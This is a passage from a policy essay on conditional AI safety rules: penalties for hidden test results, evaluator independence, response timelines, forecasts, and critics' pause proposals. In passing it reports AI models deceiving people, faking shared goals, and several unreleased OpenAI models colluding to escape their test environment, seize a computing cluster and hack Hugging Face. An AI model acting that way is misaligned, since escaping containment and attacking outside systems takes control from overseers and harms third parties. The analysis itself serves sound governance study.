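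The public may never hear about a model that stays inside the company. Brinsa calls the date when a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful facts in METR's later assessment. An unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while outsiders are still studying its predecessor. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from internal use, but each developer writes its own summaries.

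### What silence is worth

Let q be the chance that someone catches a company hiding a crossing, F the penalty, and G the profit it makes by staying silent. If the company cares only about money, it will disclose the crossing only if

q × F > G.

SB 53 caps F at $1 million per violation. To estimate G, we can consider a company that earns $500 million a year from AI, the level at which Anthropic's proposed law would start to cover a developer. This company takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The leading developers earn far more than this company.

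Suppose a new model would bring in a fifth of the company's revenue, half of that would be profit, and a positive finding would delay the release by 60 days. Then

G = $500 million × 0.2 × 0.5 × 60/365 = $8.2 million.

Even if it were certain to be caught, the company would do better to stay silent unless California could prove at least nine violations.

A penalty that scales with revenue changes this. The table uses rates of 3 percent, the rate in the EU AI Act's maximum fine for these developers, and 10 percent.

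| Delay after a positive finding | Profit from silence | Chance of being caught needed, $1 million fine | Chance needed, 3% fine ($15 million) | Chance needed, 10% fine ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $1.9 million | Not enough even at 100% | 13% | 4% |
| 60 days | $8.2 million | Not enough even at 100% | 55% | 16% |
| 180 days | $24.7 million | Not enough even at 100% | Not enough even at 100% | 49% |
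| 2 years | $100 million | Not enough even at 100% | Not enough even at 100% | Not enough even at 100% |

The percentages in the last two columns would be the same for a company a hundred times as large, because the fine grows in proportion to the profit. A fixed fine matters less as the company grows.

Neither percentage fine is enough if the delay lasts two years, about as long as some of the security work might take. A power to withdraw the model would work better, because a company caught hiding a result would lose the profit it was trying to protect.

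The inequality makes companies look worse than they are. It leaves out reputation, lawsuits after a disaster, and the concern many people at these companies have about the risks. A dangerous capability can also be good advertising. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and released the model within five weeks. But that delay was short, and a law should not rely on a company being equally candid when it could face a two-year delay.

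### Penalties and whistleblowers

Penalties for false statements are the least controversial remedy. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Anthropic would add an annual certificate of compliance, a named officer responsible for the safety framework, and fines that rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue. But Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied.

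These penalties deter lies but do little about weak tests or generous readings of the results. A company that wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" when its best estimate was 1.97 would have a good defence. Anthropic's framework would also allow fines for failing to run a required evaluation, which is much easier to prove than dishonesty.

The most prominent enforcement case so far began with an incident that outsiders could see. In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

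The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also highlights the claim that OpenAI's safety statements were deceptive. Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine against conduct that endangers the public, and it does not depend on SB 53. The lawsuit came quickly, about four months after the break-in, but this case had a victim, unlike a test result that a company keeps to itself.

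The state mostly depends on employees to reveal test results that a developer hides. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Anthropic's framework would protect all employees and contractors, require internal channels for anonymous reports, and ban contracts that restrict reporting.

The number of people who know matters a lot. If ten employees know about a hidden crossing and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

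1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 40 percent.

With thirty employees it is 79 percent, but with three it is only 14 percent. A company could therefore protect itself by showing the results to fewer people, but this would also make its safety work worse.

Internal channels are not enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, staff told the people who could fix the problem, and when that failed they needed a way to report it outside the company. But whistleblowers often own shares in the company, and they need a clear rule to point to. An employee who thinks the speed-up is 2.1 when the official estimate is 1.97 disagrees with colleagues but has not obviously found a violation.

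### Who chooses the evaluator

An independent evaluator can repeat a weak test and challenge a generous interpretation of the results, but not if the developer picks the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic's framework calls this practice "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government license evaluators, rate them on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to companies at random, especially when the stakes are high.

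Suppose there are five licensed evaluators. Four would catch a hidden crossing 80 percent of the time, and one would catch it only 20 percent of the time. A company that chooses its own can get the chance of being caught down to 20 percent. Random assignment raises it to

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 percent.

In the 60-day example with a 3 percent fine, the company needed to face at least a 55 percent chance of being caught before honesty became more profitable. Assigning evaluators at random would reach that threshold, but letting the company choose its own would not. Random assignment also changes how evaluators behave over time, because being lenient no longer wins them extra clients.

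An evaluator can still want to please the company that pays it. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a pooled industry fund or government money, along with disclosure of shareholdings and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can join a developer. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, which avoids the conflict but would be hard to extend to every important model. A pooled fund seems better than relying on nonprofits to test models for free.

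Licensing also does not settle what evaluators should check. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the annual audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework would test whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such an audit would not catch a company that had redefined its threshold or set a weak one from the start. Anthropic's version is stronger here because evaluators would give their own view of the risk and say publicly if they disagreed with the company.

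Good evaluators are scarce, which also weakens random assignment. If only two organisations can competently assess automated AI research, choosing between them at random does not help much. Evaluators' methods also differ. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She adds that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the bare model may underestimate what a user could do with it.

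### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious remedy tried so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving this access to a METR team and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees got Anthropic equipment and desks. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

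METR's other work at Anthropic that autumn was done under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. The most in-depth study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lasted from August to late October.

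| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over what METR published |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Study of AI research speed, November | Benchmark scores of unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and interviews with researchers, but no chance to try those models | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
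| Mythos 5.2 test, November | The model through a programming interface, and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
| Embedded team, from October | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; can redact within set categories, and decides what belongs in them |

Redaction removed most of the best evidence from the review with the most access and nothing from the review with the least. This is unsurprising because the most informative evidence is also what competitors would most like to have. Anthropic said it made the redactions to stop other developers speeding up, which is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say where the missing evidence mattered, but it said readers were left relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

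To fix a similar problem in OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology sensibly suggests that the developer file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone other than the developer settle disputes about redactions. Under the same rules, the public would still not see everything, but Anthropic would no longer have the final say over what it redacts.

Giving evaluators access also creates risks. An evaluator that has a model with its safeguards off becomes a target for thieves, and Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to have security that matches this risk. A small nonprofit may struggle to afford that. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also come to adopt their views, or worry about losing access if they are too harsh. This is a real concern because the field is small. Karnofsky, for example, helped METR develop if-then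 commitments before joining Anthropic and rewriting its policy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's scenario reduces this risk by splitting the job between two groups. A resident team of 10 to 12 federal examiners learns how the company works, while specialists from a national laboratory test for the same kind of danger at every company. The company also reports each quarter how much of its research is done by AI, and the examiners file their own estimates separately. If the two differ widely, the regulator would know where to look. I find this comparison the most useful idea in the scenario because it doesn't depend on any single figure being right.

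But resident teams would need many staff. The scenario's company is the twelfth the law covers, and twelve teams would need 120 to 144 people before anyone tested a model. The EU's whole evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began.

### Voluntary audits and government testers

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

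- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

The board committee may be the most useful layer, because it makes withholding a bad result harder for executives. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord also sets no threshold at which a company must stop, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control was working while the model became steadily more dangerous.

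Government testers don't depend on the company for business, and they can know things that it does not. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the US government has classified intelligence and experts on biological and nuclear weapons, but lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods, and enough people who know how to use them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

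These tests are hard to judge because the administration has kept its own testing framework secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Hiding the test questions makes sense, since a developer could train a model to handle them, but there is much less reason to hide what happens when a model fails.

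The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but the government set it up without legal power to demand access to them. The European Commission has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines also apply to incomplete and misleading answers, so the Act covers some evasions that a ban on lying would miss.

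*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers a useful test of accountability for comparing these arrangements, which is whether someone can see what the regulated party did, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. Rost judges that the US Food and Drug Administration does all three for medical devices, because it reviews evidence before sale, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. METR can see a lot inside Anthropic and ask questions, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity. The Commission has the legal power to do all three, though it learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post.

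### When enforcement discourages looking

Heavy penalties can backfire if they apply only to hiding a positive test result, because a company's safest course may then be never to produce one.

Let π be the chance that a test comes back positive, D the company's loss if it does, and t the cost of testing. A company that tests and reports honestly loses π × D + t on average. A company that does not test loses nothing, unless the law fines it an amount N for the missing test. Since a regulator can easily see that a test is missing, assume the fine is certain. The company will then test only if

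N > π × D + t.

With a 30 percent chance of a positive result, the earlier $8.2 million loss and a $1 million test, N must be at least $3.5 million. That is more than SB 53's maximum penalty, but well below the $15 million penalty needed, along with a 55 percent chance of detection, to stop a company from hiding a result.

A law can get the same effect without a fine by treating every model as past the threshold until the developer shows otherwise. Leaving a model untested then costs the company the full $8.2 million, compared with an average of $3.5 million if it tests, so it will want to test. The rule also limits generous readings of test results, because an estimate of 1.97 does not show that the true figure is below 2. If the top of the uncertainty interval were about one and a half times the central estimate, as it was in METR's benchmark estimate, Anthropic would need a central estimate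 below about 1.4 to stay clear of the rule.

Companies would complain that a buffer this large restricts them long before their models are dangerous. But it also gives them a reason to measure more precisely, whereas now they can benefit from leaving the answer vague.

However, requiring developers to show that their models lack a capability gives them a reason to choose tests on which the models do badly. The requirement therefore works only if someone else runs the tests, or at least repeats a random sample of them with better tools. Access to internal records also matters, because the requirement does nothing about models the regulator has never heard of.

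Companies need some protection when they report their own mistakes. Competition authorities offer leniency to firms that confess to a cartel, and an AI regulator could reduce the fine for a developer that promptly reports that it failed to notice a model crossing a capability threshold or that a safeguard broke. If a regulator had fined Anthropic heavily for the eleven-month classifier gap it disclosed, other developers would have learned not to look for gaps in their own safeguards.

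## Whether triggers can act in time if AI advances within a few years

Even if every developer reported its test results honestly, a trigger could still act too late. It works only if models take longer to cross the buffer, from the warning level to the dangerous one, than people take to respond:

time to cross the buffer > detection + decision + compliance.

Detection ends when someone notices that a model has reached the warning level. Decision covers outside review and an official ruling, and compliance means putting the safeguards in place.

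Suppose a developer reports on its risks every six months, the longest interval Anthropic's policy allows. A model that reaches the warning level just after one report may go unnoticed until the next. If outside review then takes one month, the ruling takes two and the safeguards take three, the whole response takes 12 months. With a buffer that lasts nine months, the safeguards arrive three months after the first dangerous model. If AI starts to progress twice as fast, the same buffer lasts four and a half months, and the safeguards are seven and a half months late.

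Detection takes six months at worst. If a model reaches the warning level at a random moment, detection takes three months on average and the whole response takes nine, so the rule has an even chance of taking effect within the nine-month buffer. It cannot take effect within the shorter buffer, because review, ruling and safeguards alone take six months.

| Design | Detection | Review and ruling | Safeguards | Months until the public is protected | Nine-month buffer | Buffer halved |
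|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every six months | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 late | 7.5 late |
| Test every two weeks | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 to spare | 2 late |
| Test every two weeks, safeguards built in advance | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 to spare | 0.5 to spare |
| Test every two weeks, automatic hold on the model | 0.5 | During the hold | During the hold | 0.5 | 8.5 to spare | 4 to spare |

Detection is the easiest step to shorten. Testing more often takes more staff time and computing, but it doesn't require anyone to rush a ruling or build safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary. Evaluators who work inside the company, as METR's team does at Anthropic, could rerun quick tests every two weeks. They could not rerun an eight-week laboratory trial that often, so the trigger would have to be based on quick tests, which are better at ruling out danger than at proving it.

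The automatic hold saves the most time. If the developer must stop using a model as soon as a test comes back positive or unclear, the review and the ruling can take as long as they need. The delay then burdens the developer instead of the public. That burden could be enormous if the developer must wait for protection against state-backed thieves, which may take years to build. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly for this reason.

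Detection can also be slower than the rules allow. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic missed a deadline in its own policy. For some models deployed internally, the policy required Anthropic to publish, within 30 days, an explanation of how the model changed the company's earlier risk analysis.

### How much time there may be

The halved buffer is a realistic case. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A nine-month buffer would last about seven months at 1.3 times the earlier pace and three months at 3 times.

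Growth in AI's hacking ability may have sped up by a similar amount. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. If a rule's buffer were two doublings wide, models would now cross it in eight months instead of sixteen.

A single model can also use up most of a buffer at once. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models exploit known software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. A seven-month jump would leave two months of a nine-month buffer, and a 13-month jump would leave none.

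The evidence of a jump in AI's ability to *find* flaws is weaker. In May, serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but companies had also started spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview to look for flaws. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Outsiders were slow to agree even about the clearer jump. Some thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of the model. Both models also scored so close to the maximum on several tests that the results could not show which was better. An agency working from the same public evidence might have needed more than two months to rule.

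How soon all this matters depends on when AI can take over AI research, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios, published an update with some of the shortest timelines. Everyone who wrote it expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

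Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts quickly. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Their most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. METR's report implied a speedup of at least that size. Lifland and colleagues then tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the new estimate, gave a median arrival date of February 2027.

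These methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on data from Anthropic and some rely on its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. The authors also published in a hurry and say there may be modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

A much larger panel expects slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The panel's definition was a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought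 80 percent likely.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050; 25% chance by 2039 |
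| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

The difference between the milestones does not explain a gap of more than twenty years, although a company could automate its own research long before AI was ready for every office job. The panel also answered before METR's autumn estimate, and AI was already nearing one of its short-term forecasts. The experts were asked to predict the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

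Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one that AI had found. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow.

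This record is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, though not to accept 2027 as settled. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, points out that Epoch AI's general tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. Progress could also slow if AI companies run short of data, or if skills learned on problems with checkable answers fail to carry over to messier work. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, a date between the two sets of forecasts.

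For a legislator, the uncertainty matters more than the median forecast. Most of the SAFE AI Act might take effect in September 2028, which would be early if the panel is right but too late for the first superhuman researcher if the AI Futures Project is right.

### The case against waiting for a trigger

Many critics with short timelines think developers have already passed the point where a sensible rule would have stopped them. Michael Dickens's *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines rules that people might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or pretend to share their goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done all of this or come close. Dickens therefore wants developers to pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and those safeguards are in place.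 He thinks a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't strictly met each condition.

The containment example is no longer hypothetical. Before the July break-in at Hugging Face, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models had worked together to get out of their test environment and take over one of the company's computing clusters.

Nobody signed the 2020 commitment, and a real one would probably have contained mistakes. The phrase "some degree of agentic capabilities" now describes ordinary coding assistants. But Dickens is right that once a model can do something without causing a disaster, people tend to move the threshold to something it can't yet do. Each move may be reasonable, but the combined effect can be that nobody ever has to stop.

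Oliver Habryka of LessWrong objects that work on if-then rules took the place of a push for direct limits on AI. Around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose what to ask governments for. Habryka and others wanted them to say that progress was already too fast and to press for direct limits, mainly on the computing power companies could use for training. Many others thought it was too early to ask for a slowdown. They built tests that could show when AI had reached a set capability, and worked with companies and governments on what should happen then. Habryka estimates that around 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went into such plans.

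A METR employee disputes how much talent that organisation took, saying only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Others point out that much research on making models safe continued throughout. Habryka's estimate is hard to check, and nobody knows whether the same people could have won direct limits. If short timelines are right, the field still lost valuable time, because it spent three of its few remaining years on tests that turned out to be inconclusive.

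Another objection is that many triggers are tied to the wrong event, a model's public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release suits products such as medical devices, which mostly do harm once people use them, but that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, if thieves steal it or employees misuse it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt adds that releases are already rushed and complicated, which makes them a bad time to impose further requirements.

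This matters most for automated AI research, where the danger comes from internal use. A company could keep its best model unreleased for months and use it to build the next one without ever triggering a release rule. Internal models can also change continuously, with no launch date to prompt a new test. Disclosure laws have a similar gap. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out.

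Even a rule about internal use may depend on people agreeing that a model has reached a milestone. Lifland and colleagues warn that by the time people agree, developers may have passed more dangerous milestones. The long dispute over whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace shows how this could happen.

The critics can also cite Karnofsky, a leading promoter of if-then commitments. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived "in the next few years", nobody should assume the commitments would be developed enough to contain them, though he thought the commitments might still help. He also expected that many of the tests and safeguards of the time could look ill-conceived a year or two later.

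By 2026, Karnofsky had gone further, and he now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act. This is the most damaging objection, because even daily testing doesn't help if the results don't convince the people who have to decide. An automatic hold avoids the problem, but a legislature has to agree to the hold before it has the evidence.

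### What the critics would do instead

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by IFP's count, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say how to decide when to do so.

Lifland and colleagues added some detail a week later, setting out four options for the United States. They recommend starting with the simplest, moving to one of the two middle options, and then working up to the most demanding.

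The first is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. Staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, so a company might have to spend at least 70 percent on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Since regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, the company would have to publish the code and results from the 25 percent, with a few exceptions. If it used this share to improve its models, it would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could then use.

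Lifland and colleagues would start the safety share at about 5 percent to see whether the arrangement works. They would also bar companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside, because a company could otherwise get customers to do its research. The government would measure the most capable models and adjust the shares in response.

The third option allows companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a much longer version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes, and like that wait, it has more effect when AI greatly speeds up research. If the company released a model during the nine months, the public would also have access to it before the company used it to build a successor. Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research.

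The fourth option, and the one they think would be best if governments could do it well, limits the risk itself. Outside assessors with access like an employee's would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a future period, and the company would have to stay below a ceiling. Their example is an average of 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of avoiding disaster for 17 months would be

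0.99<sup>3 × 17</sup> = 60 percent.

That leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster, about the level Lifland and colleagues think a good system could reach if the United States acted alone and stayed ahead of China. They put the risk at 75 percent if AI development continues at full speed. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI figures are illustrative guesses. No assessor has a tested way to tell a 1 percent monthly risk from a 3 percent one, and a company would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower number.

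The paper also describes weaknesses in the simpler options. Fixed shares slow AI most while it is still fairly weak, although extra time would be worth more later, when the risks are higher and better models can help with safety research. A risk ceiling avoids this problem, but a government could more easily use it to punish a company it dislikes.

These proposals are partly conditional on capability thresholds. Lifland and colleagues were confident that strict pacing should begin roughly when companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. In the summer they disagreed about whether strict pacing was worth starting immediately, though they all wanted to pilot a moderate version. By November, with the superhuman researcher apparently close, they were calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

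Habryka also says that if he had been asked in advance for the ideal time to halt AI development, he would probably have chosen the level of capability that he expected models to reach in early 2027. He thinks humanity would have been better off pausing in 2023, but coordinating a sudden pause then never seemed feasible to him. He wanted regulation to slow AI, ideally in steps, until development had in effect paused.

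Other critics would start with a ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. This is also an if-then rule, but meeting the condition lifts a restriction instead of imposing one. Slow testing would then delay the benefits of AI rather than expose people to a dangerous model. However, scientists might never reach a consensus, and someone would still have to decide which systems were on the way to superintelligence.

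In 2024, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty", based on the *Science* paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. Countries including the United States and China would agree in advance to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. One sceptical reader asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. The objection is fair unless the halt starts well before that point and the countries can already check one another's compliance.

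*Coordinated Pausing* described an earlier version for companies. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, which would pause related work too. They would resume only under set conditions, after studying the danger and putting precautions in place. A company would lose less by reporting a dangerous result, because its competitors would also pause.

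| Proposal | Before any test result | What a test or assessment changes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop making frontier models more capable | Nothing |
| Minimum computing shares | Most computing goes to customers and safety research | The government raises or lowers the shares |
| Nine-month-old models only | Companies cannot use newer models for AI research | Nothing, unless the law caps capability instead of age |
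| Risk ceiling | Companies must stay below the ceiling | A company above it must slow down or add safeguards |
| Ban on superintelligence | Development is illegal | Agreement that it is safe helps to lift the ban |
| Conditional treaty | Development continues | Signs of approaching loss of control halt unsafe training |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first column. Almost everyone would eventually let evidence change the rules, but the critics do not want development to continue at full speed until that evidence arrives.

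### Replies to the critics

Karnofsky's main reply is that governments were not willing to slow AI down. He has seen more interest in conditional rules than in an immediate slowdown, and almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. He therefore thinks the last few years are stronger evidence against calls to pause now than against if-then commitments. He also expects that if Anthropic paused alone, it would "look deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He argues that a company has more credibility when it proposes calling off a race it is winning.

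Karnofsky works for Anthropic, which profits if this argument succeeds. The argument was also stronger when he made it in February 2026 than it is now. By December, the employees had signed their letter, Amodei had asked for a law that could block training, and members of Congress had proposed bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of this amounts to a halt, and none of the bills has passed. But critics can reasonably say that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, so a company should not treat it as outside its control.

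Amodei objects to stopping mainly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the United States is. Lifland and colleagues put its lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. They estimate that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. They think the United States could use most of that year to reduce the risk and speed up again if China came too close.

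A year is not very long for a rule that only the United States adopts. It is more than enough for the three months of safeguards in the first example, but too short for a company to finish two years of security work. Without that security, the lead is worth less, because China could steal the models. Lifland and colleagues suggest that slowing AI while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead at the most dangerous levels of capability.

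IFP emphasises the economic growth and new medicines that a slowdown would lose, and proposes a middle course. Governments would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to applications of existing AI, safety research or defences for society. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, so people who want to slow it from its present pace would not accept this arrangement.

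For now, IFP recommends 23 preparatory steps that it considers worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. The steps should focus on serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

Only three of the 23 recommendations have much to do with if-then rules. Recommendation 6 is for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to write guidelines that include risk thresholds and if-then commitments. Recommendations 22 and 23 are to develop similar guidelines with China and with other countries that have AI institutes. The other 20 would go ahead regardless of what AI can do. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, tighter controls on chip exports, screening of DNA orders and more electricity for data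 centres.

Recommendation 6 is also much weaker than a trigger. IFP does not ask the government or companies to commit to following the guidelines, and crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of moving resources. The recommendation would still give officials a ready plan, which could cut weeks or months from the decision step.

Governments cannot yet check in detail how a foreign data centre uses its chips, so an agreement made today would need large-scale inspections or shutdowns. IFP proposes funding devices that infer the type of work from a data centre's power use, and spot checks that rerun a small sample of its computations. By its count, barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. IFP also thinks that tighter chip controls and measures against copying and theft could, in the best case, extend the American lead to more than two years, about long enough for the slow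 security work.

Low-regret preparation is easy to support if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2050, but much of it will come too late if AI arrives in 2027. New power lines take about ten years on average to plan, approve and build, and even hiring enough government testers could take longer than the buffer lasts. Lifland and colleagues also favor preparation, but they would start piloting actual limits at the same time. This seems better if timelines are short, because officials can tighten an existing small limit faster than they can create a new one.

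### Changes that would satisfy some critics

Several changes to a conditional rule would meet particular objections:

- Making the rule apply to training and internal use would deal with the danger that METR and Greenblatt describe.
- Frequent tests by embedded evaluators, with an automatic hold after a positive or unclear result, would satisfy people who like the design but think it is too slow.
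- Requiring companies to spend 5 to 20 percent of their computing power on published safety research now, with stricter limits once AI can replace their software engineers, would give Lifland and colleagues much of what they asked for in the summer. It would fall short of the pause they called for in November.
- Agreeing on thresholds and inspections with China in advance would help supporters of a treaty, and would let a hold last longer than the American lead.
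- Setting the thresholds below what today's models can do would bring about the pause that Dickens wants, but most people who supported the rule as a compromise would then reject it.

Other changes would satisfy none of these critics:

- more detailed risk reports that do not oblige anyone to act;
- clearer thresholds that the developer can still rewrite;
- thresholds that only require officials to consider a response;
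- strict limits that apply only when a company releases a model;
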